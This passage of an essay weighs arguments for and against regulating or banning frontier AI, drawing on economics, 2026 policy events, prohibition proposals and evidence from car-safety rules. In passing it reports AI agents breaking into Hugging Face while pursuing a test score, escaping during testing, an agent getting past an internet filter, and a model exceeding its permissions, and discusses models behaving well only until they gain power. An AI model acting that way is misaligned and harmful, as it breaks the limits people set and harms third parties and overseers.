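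Hayek's argument is stronger against central planning than against safety rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on poisonous substances and recognised that prices do not account for a factory's smoke. Knowledge of frontier models is also much less scattered than knowledge of an economy. A few companies hold most of it, and a government could require them to share it. Nobody reliably knows how a much more capable model will behave, which is equally a reason to distrust regulators and developers who claim to know.

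Even a well-informed regulator may end up serving the firms it ought to restrain, a problem known as regulatory capture. George Stigler set out the economic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars. The firms therefore hire lobbyists, while the customers have too little at stake to read the bill. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from road haulage.

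Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules often have sincere supporters too. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they removed the competition for a day. In the AI version, the people who fear catastrophe are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers.

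Some evidence supports this suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a column in favour of regulation, complains that the industry welcomes rules only when it has designed them. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout says that, along with regulation, AI companies have asked for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and preemption of state laws. Each would be worth a lot to them. Thierer also quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", because compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones.

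But the risk of regulatory capture is more a reason to write a law carefully than a reason to have no law. A duty that applies only to the few largest developers creates no paperwork for a start-up, although it may discourage the start-up from growing past the threshold. Firms can also lobby against rules when that is more profitable. A company that persuades Congress to cancel state safety laws without replacing them has obtained something valuable from the government, just as Stigler described.

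### What a two-year delay costs

The most urgent argument is that delaying AI harms people it would have helped sooner. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". The underlying point is sound, and Amodei, who wants regulation, accepts it too, but "murder" is an exaggeration because a legislator who delays a drug by mistake does not intend to kill anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a milder version of the argument in an October 2026 interview that the Los Angeles Times column quotes. He wanted a "lighter touch" and said that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology".

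Suppose AI would bring benefits of $500 billion a year, and a rule makes all of them arrive two years late. The cost is

2 × $500 billion = $1 trillion

The rule is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $20 trillion, as in the earlier example. To be worth its cost, it must lower the chance of that disaster by more than

$1 trillion ÷ $20 trillion = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

These figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning. A rule can't remove more risk than there is, so whether this one could be worthwhile depends on how likely the disaster would be without it.

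| Chance of the disaster without the rule | Share of that chance the rule must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 4% | More than all of it, so the rule can't pay |
| 5% | All of it |
| 10% | Half |
| 25% | A fifth |

Two people can agree about the benefits of AI, the damage it could do and the delay regulation would cause, yet reach opposite conclusions because one puts the chance of that damage at 2% and the other at 20%. Much of the disagreement over AI regulation has this form. Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", and anyone who puts the chance at practically zero will reject almost any delay. But his objection does not cover AI that does harm while pursuing some other goal, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they were only trying to score well on a test.

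The same calculation works with annual risk. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year and the rule permanently halves it, the total reduction in risk passes 5 percentage points, enough to justify the delay, after about 11 years. If the chance is 0.01% a year, that takes more than a thousand years.

The result also depends on the size of the disaster and the length of the delay. If the disaster were human extinction, valued at $8,000 trillion as before, the rule would break even by lowering its chance by one in 8,000. If a safety review delayed the benefits by 30 days instead of two years, it would cost about $41 billion and would need to lower the original risk by only about a fifth of a percentage point. An opponent of regulation can reply that AI might itself prevent disasters, such as a pandemic, so a delay adds risk as well as removing it. The example is a strong argument against slow or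 sweeping rules, but a much weaker one against a quick check on a few models, unless the danger is very small.

### Laws that already apply

Many opponents of regulation say that new rules are unnecessary because existing laws have hardly been tried. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) makes this argument, as does Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael told an interviewer that existing laws were "more than sufficient" for AI laboratories. He based this on his own reading and on what Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had told him (Infobae, *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios*, 2026).

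These laws go beyond fraud and faulty products. Federal law makes it a crime to break into computers. The FTC can act against deceptive practices and unfair ones, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Such laws don't restrict useful products until something goes wrong, so they avoid most of the delay in the example.

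An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The investigation shows that the government can examine these companies without a new AI law. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. It has to obtain an order and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

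Lina Khan, President Biden's FTC chair and a well-known opponent of large technology companies, also thinks existing law applies to AI executives. Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, reports her view that a 1934 Supreme Court decision already outlaws a "race to the bottom". The case appears to be *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, about sweets that shops sold to children as a kind of lottery. Manufacturers who disliked the practice had to copy it or lose business, and the Court let the FTC stop it as unfair competition. A developer that pushes its rivals to cut safety work by cutting its own is in a position similar to Keppel's, though no court seems to have applied the decision to AI safety. Khan wants prosecutors to use existing laws aggressively, which is far from what most opponents of regulation want.

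On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who judge whether a company that builds or uses AI has an adequate system for obeying the law. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department said companies should have rigorous internal controls and should find and fix problems quickly, but that it would not be a "general regulator". A company that fears prosecution has a reason to take care in advance, so existing law achieves some of what regulation would.

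Existing law leaves gaps, however. Computer-crime law mostly requires intent, and OpenAI says it never intended its agents to attack anyone. Teachout, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, replies that people who want to avoid responsibility often say this. A court might agree with her, but that will be uncertain until one rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants a law requiring a company to notify the victims when its agents break into their systems, according to Leong (2026), in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*. His request suggests that existing law does not clearly require this. In Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*, he complains that washing machines have more safety rules than AI. The comparison is fair for advance inspection, but it ignores the lawsuits and investigations that makers of both can face. The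 largest gap is still the disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company could not pay all the damages, however many laws victims could sue under.

### Companies that stop themselves

Opponents of regulation can also point out that developers paused or shelved some work in 2026 without a government order. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Days later, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that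 OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

These decisions were expensive, and they are evidence that managers do not always choose speed. Commercial pressure is probably part of the explanation. Business customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so a developer has good reason not to release one. That pressure is much weaker for a research model that the company never plans to sell, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the pauses also followed incidents. They show that companies respond to trouble they have seen, but a catastrophe might come without an earlier incident to warn them.

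Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public statement of the precautions it takes as its models improve, is the best evidence on how far a promise of restraint can be trusted. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a decent argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the change makes the commitment weakest when the race is closest, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called self-regulation alone insufficient, Leong reports. Self-regulation also provides no remedy against a developer that skips the checks.

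Voluntary promises can still gain some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the White House's September agreement with six technology companies, notes that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If most developers hire auditors, a jury may think a developer without one was negligent. Self-restraint and existing law would then be stronger together than either is alone, but only after someone has been harmed and has sued.

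### What the Trump administration opposes, and what it does

The Trump administration is the most powerful opponent of AI regulation. Its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance", which the administration promises to win. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Supporters of a single standard, such as Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, fear that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). But the Senate had already rejected a broad ban on state AI laws by 99 votes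 to 1.

The public language has hardly changed since. In September 2026 Trump promised that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry and pointed to the existing justice system (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). Ten days later the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. In an October memorandum, the Justice Department told officials to advise on proposals that promote SI "without burdensome regulation" (quoted in Bracewell, 2026, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

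The government's actions have changed more. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a major reversal, and Dean Ball thought the voluntary programme had turned into prior approval. In the autumn Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force whose leaders include Michael and Ferguson. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force has no statutory authority, but its members have other powers. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened uncooperative laboratories with export controls, which require a government licence to send sensitive technology abroad. He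 claimed that Anthropic came under such controls two hours after it refused to withdraw a model that the government believed had been compromised. Infobae notes that his account had no independent confirmation.

In November Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit that people had to watch the technology and be careful with it, but he opposed any strict regulation (Excélsior, *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*). The same month Michael promised a public list of the laws that already cover AI laboratories. He warned that without a framework Americans trusted, there would be "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He had reason to worry, since Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and more than half of voters had told an exit poll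 that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The administration opposes binding rules but has kept and used a good deal of power over particular companies. Supporters of permissionless innovation should find that uncomfortable. Hayek wanted governments to act through general rules announced in advance, so that people could plan around them. Developers can read a statute and challenge it in court, but they can't easily plan around an official who may restrict their exports at short notice.

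### Normal technology, and machines beyond any rule

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a different position from the opponents of regulation they are sometimes grouped with. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adapted to them slowly. They expect the same of AI, and they think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring it, limiting what it can access and maintaining good cybersecurity. They oppose licensing models or restricting who may have them, because they think harm depends mostly on how people use a model, and that confining AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

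Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust calculations like the one about delay, because they don't think anybody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience, but they want the government to pay for much of it and require some of it. They support incident reporting, whistleblower protection, better public defences, and research to reduce the uncertainty. A legal duty to report incidents is regulation, so they oppose prior approval, not public rules in general. The July break-in gives some support to their case for better defences and for reporting, since better ordinary security might have prevented it and the public depended on OpenAI to disclose its part.

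A much older argument assumes that AI will become more intelligent than people. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy could protect people from AI, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent" the measures of a lesser one. By the same reasoning, laws written by people should also fail. Kurzweil did favour regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology. He hoped that AI would live inside human bodies and brains and would share human values "because it will be us".

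Hibbard replied in 2006 that people should design AI so that it does not want to harm them and so has no reason to look for a way around the rules. He was not reassured by the idea that AI would be us, because the values of some humans have caused misery for others. A few people with vastly greater intelligence and the usual competitive instincts, he argued, could create a society that almost nobody else would choose.

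Kurzweil's argument also has a gap, because a law can bind the people who want to build a superintelligent machine before it exists, even if the machine itself might evade any law. The company building it has staff, offices and bank accounts, and needs to buy chips. If he was right that nobody could control the machine afterwards, that is a poor reason to leave its builders unregulated, and anyone who doesn't share his confidence that the machine will be us could take it as a reason to forbid them to build it.

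## The case for prohibition

Supporters of prohibition believe that nobody knows how to control a machine much more intelligent than people, and that regulating its builders won't change this. They want everyone to stop trying to build one, at least until somebody knows how to control it.

### Joy, McKibben and relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for prohibition in an essay for Wired (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules. All three might produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories from scarce materials, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, and Joy feared that knowledge alone would soon be enough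 to cause mass destruction.

He thought defences would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves, so he proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would have created threats to itself. An AI developer has a similar problem if its model weights can be stolen.

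Joy admitted that relinquishment would be hard to verify. Inspectors could separate most military nuclear work from commercial work, but this was harder to do with the new technologies. Governments would have to inspect private companies on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to report their colleagues.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben reached a similar conclusion in *Enough* (2003), but he worried more that the technologies would work than that they would fail. He argued that a child whose parents had chosen her genes could never be sure that her achievements were her own, and that machines better than people at everything would leave people with little worth doing. He thought a society could decide that it had enough technology, much as the Amish judge a new device by its effect on their community. Proving the technologies safe would not answer this argument, because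 it doesn't depend on anything going wrong. But it rests on a view of the good life that many people reject.

### Hughes's reply

James Hughes told Hibbard in 2006 that the regulatory approach deserved more attention. He then answered Joy in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007). He agreed that the dangers were real but opposed bans because he thought they "cannot and will not be implemented".

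Hughes's first reason was that governments won't give up a technology that also does a lot of good. Many scientists wanted the world to renounce nuclear weapons after 1945, but the nuclear powers thought they needed them, and no international body could make them stop. Countries also wanted nuclear power, which produces material that can be used in bombs. In 1957 they created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the agency has also investigated countries suspected of using power stations as cover for a weapons programme. He thought such agencies had made the only progress, "and that slight".

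Hughes's second reason was that defence requires much of the same research. Joy had called America's renunciation of biological weapons a "shining example", but Hughes pointed out that a country that had also given up all work on smallpox, anthrax and Ebola could not have developed vaccines against them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Diplomats later tried to add spot inspections, but the Bush administration refused in 2001, citing trade secrets and its own defensive research. Hughes calls this a withdrawal from the convention, but the United States remained a member and rejected only the proposed inspections.

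The third reason was that giving up technology is also dangerous, because better technology could protect people from new diseases, natural disasters and old age. Hughes wrote that over several decades, renunciation "may be more existentially risky than technological progress".

He wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories and punish violations with anything from economic sanctions to military force. Governments would also pay for defensive research, because no company can profit from preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. Like Hibbard, he thought that only a popular movement could force companies and governments to accept such a system, and he admitted that it might sound as unrealistic as a ban.

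His examples weaken his own proposal nearly as much as they weaken Joy's. A government that won't let inspectors into its laboratories to enforce a ban probably won't let them in to enforce safety rules either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a partial ban. It forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons but lets them run nuclear power stations, and few of those members have built a weapon. Countries have also given up useful products, such as the ozone-destroying chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol.

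Hughes does show that a ban needs a line between dangerous and useful activities that inspectors can check. He doubted that AI had one, because dangerous research might happen anywhere on the internet, which made the idea of a "facility" irrelevant. That was reasonable in 2007, but frontier developers now train their models in enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a small biology laboratory.

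### How Yudkowsky came to want a ban

Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that government inspectors could not recognise a safe design, and he hoped his own institute would find one first. By 2022 he was saying publicly that it had not found one and probably would not. In *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

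He had changed his mind more about government than about AI. He still thought no official could recognise a safe design, but officials can enforce a ban on large training runs without recognising one, because they can count chips. The ban also meets his earlier challenge to Hibbard to name a rule specific enough to enforce, and it relies on controlling chips, as Hibbard's answer did.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave their reasons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers do not design a modern AI piece by piece. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, and nobody can read its goals in those numbers. Those goals may differ from the ones the developers trained for. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply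 almost none. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more intelligent than people at almost everything, would pursue its own goals with resources that people need to live. It might also kill people to stop them building a rival. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they could not learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

If the argument is right, licensing would not help, because regulators know no more than companies about how to control such a machine. Even a careful, licensed company would kill everyone by building one.

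Most researchers accept that developers can't read a model's goals from its weights. The comparison with evolution is more doubtful, because evolution had no plan, while developers choose the training data, watch what the model does and retrain it. Current models usually do what their users ask, which is some evidence that training can teach them roughly what people want. Yudkowsky replies, as he did to Hibbard about the tiny smiley faces, that a machine may behave well only until it has the power to do something else. That is possible, but accepting it would make good behaviour by today's models almost worthless as evidence, and the possibility falls well short of showing that everyone would die.

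### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

Yudkowsky wrote his *Time* essay in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. The letter asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. No laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company within months. Protest groups have continued to demand a pause.

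The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, had a narrower target and no time limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories wanted "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. In the organisers' own poll, 64% of people agreed and 5% preferred the status quo, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Those figures show that the idea appeals to people, but they don't measure what people would give up for it.

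### What a halt would require

The statement did not explain how a prohibition would work. Four MIRI researchers, including Scher and Abecassis, filled in the details in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

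The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover new models well behind the frontier. People could keep using existing ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Running at half their rated speed, 16 of these chips perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second, so to reach the upper limit they would need

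10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

They would reach the lower limit in about two weeks. The rule would therefore make it slow to train a large model in secret, but not a small one.

Small models are a problem because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could be trained without anyone's approval. The treaty would stop research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise the coalition would have to keep lowering its limits until they covered home computers. To enforce this, governments would interview the people with the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands, and encourage whistleblowers. Scher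 and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse these powers, but they argue that letting a company build a superintelligence would put far more power in a few people's hands.

The case for prohibition does not require certainty that AI would kill everyone, because its proponents consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. In one survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

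A halt might last for decades. With the earlier invented figure of $500 billion a year in benefits, a 20-year halt would cost $10 trillion. If extinction is again valued at $8,000 trillion, the halt must lower its probability by more than

$10 trillion ÷ $8,000 trillion = 0.00125, or one-eighth of a percentage point

If the risk is 10%, that is only one-eightieth of it. A person could doubt that the treaty would last long and still think it worth signing.

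The result changes greatly if AI would save lives on the scale that Hughes hoped. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could soon prevent half of those deaths, a 20-year halt would lead to 600 million preventable deaths, equal to 7.5% of the eight billion people alive. The halt would then be worthwhile only if it removed most of a 10% risk. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* (2026) mentions a man who said he had terminal lung cancer and asked the congresswoman to reconsider, because AI research might save him. The treaty would allow specialised medical AI, which should reduce the number of deaths, and counting future generations would favour the halt. However, supporters should credit the halt only with removing the risk that would remain under good regulation.

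### Testing before the danger exists

The risk that would remain under regulation depends largely on whether developers can test for safety before they build something dangerous. Amodei thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, which already misbehave in ways worth studying. On this view, a developer can make each model slightly more capable than the last, test it, and stop if the results get worse.

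Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so the developer may discover it only after training the model. By then somebody could steal or misuse the model, and governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems too powerful to correct.

More tests would not necessarily help. If a model passes every one of 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble the situations it will face. But nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to seize power.

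The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the testing itself was dangerous. But they misbehaved while the damage was still small, and they left written reasoning for outsiders to study, which is what gradual testing is supposed to achieve. The incident would support Amodei's view more strongly if OpenAI had acted on the warnings it received in May and June.

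### Is a conditional ban just strict prior approval?

A rule against building a superintelligence until somebody shows that it is safe resembles prior approval, including Hibbard's proposed licences, but the main legal difference is who can lift the restriction. An approval agency has applicants, deadlines and officials who can grant permission. The 2025 statement named no such authority, and its second condition would let an unwilling public block even a machine that every scientist considered safe. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for researchers to build a record of solving misalignment problems over several years. They want any later work confined to a single, internationally monitored project. A private company could not end their ban by submitting better evidence about its own model.

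A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on other systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies would then need authorisation to develop such systems and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

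The definition of superintelligence would therefore determine whether a company faces a ban or an application process. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors define it as AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Under the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system only has to match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which some current models arguably do.

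The bill would also ban any system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do this, so Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw existing frontier systems. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement.

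Better drafting could fix the definitions, but enforcing a ban on traits before training begins would be harder. Developers often can't know in advance which abilities a model will have, and under this bill a reckless violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. The MIRI treaty avoids this problem by banning training runs based on their size, which inspectors can measure beforehand. But that rule would stop many harmless models, and it would miss a dangerous one if someone found a way to train it with less computation.

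## What regulation of cars, air and the ozone layer achieved

The rules on cars and pollution that Hibbard took as models for regulating AI are meant to reduce the harm a product does while people keep using it. Car safety and air quality in the United States, and the ozone layer, are good tests of whether such rules work, because researchers have been measuring and disputing the results for decades.

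### What Congress required of carmakers

Road crashes killed 47,700 Americans in 1964, O'Shea (2020) writes in *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*. According to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, carmakers then spent 23 cents per car on safety research and $700 per car on each year's new models, mostly on styling.

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, passed that September, required the U.S. government to issue safety standards based on existing ones by the end of January 1967, and new and revised standards a year later. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. It would set a minimum level of performance, for example in protecting the driver in a crash. Nobody could sell or import a new car that didn't meet the standards. Responsibility for setting them soon passed to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety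 Administration (NHTSA).

Manufacturers certified their own cars and did not need prior approval to sell them, but the government could inspect their records and ask a court to stop sales. The power to stop sales was a much greater threat than the fines, which were trivial at $1,000 per car and no more than $400,000 for a related series of violations. *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* (Keller, 2017) reports that General Motors made $1.7 billion in 1964, which means it made enough to cover the maximum fine in about two hours.

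Congress also preempted state standards that differed from a federal one on the same aspect of a car's performance. But it kept liability, so a company that met every standard could still lose a lawsuit. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable in the same way.

Henry Ford II complained that many of the first standards were technically unfeasible and warned that his company might "have to close down". Ford stayed in business, and Americans kept driving, covering four times as many miles in 2012 as in 1960. The number of lives the rules saved is harder to determine.

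### Counting the lives saved

In 1966, 5.50 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. Keller puts the rate at 3.34 in 1980 and 1.12 in 2015. But the rate had already fallen by more than two-thirds before there were any federal standards, from about 18 in 1925 according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although it rose slightly in the early 1960s. Simply comparing the rates before and after the act would credit it with a decline that began forty years earlier.

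NHTSA therefore tried to isolate the effect of the cars themselves. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. He relied on dozens of earlier agency studies, which compared crashes in cars built just before and just after manufacturers added a device.

Kahane illustrates his method with a hypothetical 1,000 drivers who die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology. An energy-absorbing steering column cuts such deaths by 12.1%, leaving 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts prevent 42% of those, leaving 510, and airbags prevent 25.3% of the remainder, leaving 381. Kahane ran this calculation backwards. He started with the deaths in the government's crash records, put back the risk that each device had removed, and counted the difference. For every 381 drivers who died in such crashes in cars with all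 three devices, he inferred that the equipment had saved 619 others.

He then split the fall in occupants' deaths per mile into a part due to vehicles, including seat belt use, and a part due to everything else, such as better roads, better medicine and an older population of drivers. Multiplying the two gives the overall risk.

| Year | Risk due to the vehicle | Risk due to everything else | Deaths per mile |
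|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1983 | 87 | 51 | 44 |
| 2012 | 44 | 43 | 19 |

Safer vehicles account for about half of an 81% improvement. Most of their effect came late, because drivers replace their cars slowly and the first standards did little for people in older ones. Most of the early decline had other causes, including baby boomers aging out of their most dangerous driving years.

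Kahane's estimate of 613,501 lives saved also includes lives saved by devices that manufacturers fitted before a standard required them, and by others that no standard ever required. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved in 2012. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, largely because states began to fine people for not wearing belts that had been in their cars for years. Those state laws were regulation too, but they applied to drivers, not manufacturers.

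In an earlier study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) tested the federal standards more directly, using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and adjusting for vehicle type and age. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. Kahane's figures for the same years add up to only about 14,000. Both found a substantial benefit, but their estimates differ too much for any total to be treated as precise.

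### Do people drive worse in safer cars?

Kahane started from crashes that had happened. If people had driven faster because their cars were safer, and crashed more as a result, he would have counted the lives that belts saved in those extra crashes without subtracting the deaths they caused.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had offset the 1966 car safety standards by taking more risks. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the standards and found no overall benefit. In his analysis, cars protected their occupants better, but there were more accidents and more pedestrians died.

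The theory can be tested on pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's belt can't protect. If belts make drivers careless, deaths in these groups should rise as more drivers buckle up. Robertson found instead that cars subject to the federal standards had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with people outside them. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

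Garbacz later published contrary results, in which higher belt use was associated with more deaths. Cohen and Einav suggested in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* that people buckle up when they think the roads are dangerous, so belt use can be high where deaths are high even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, they used the changes in belt use that followed new state laws between 1983 and 1997. A law that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, twice as much as a law that police could enforce only after stopping the driver for something else.

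One study found that each extra percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year and had no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. It estimated that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The government had claimed 5,536, so official estimates of the benefit were probably too high.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and added 22 years of data. The stricter laws cut deaths among occupants by 5% to 9%, while the effect of the weaker laws was smaller and depended on the statistical method. Most tests showed no increase in deaths among people outside the car, but a few did, mainly those that gave populous states more weight.

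Whether drivers offset safety features by taking more risks is not quite settled. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) pointed out that most earlier tests had found some offset, although those tests used national or state totals, which can't show what individual drivers do. Their own study followed individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers were using the extra safety to travel faster.

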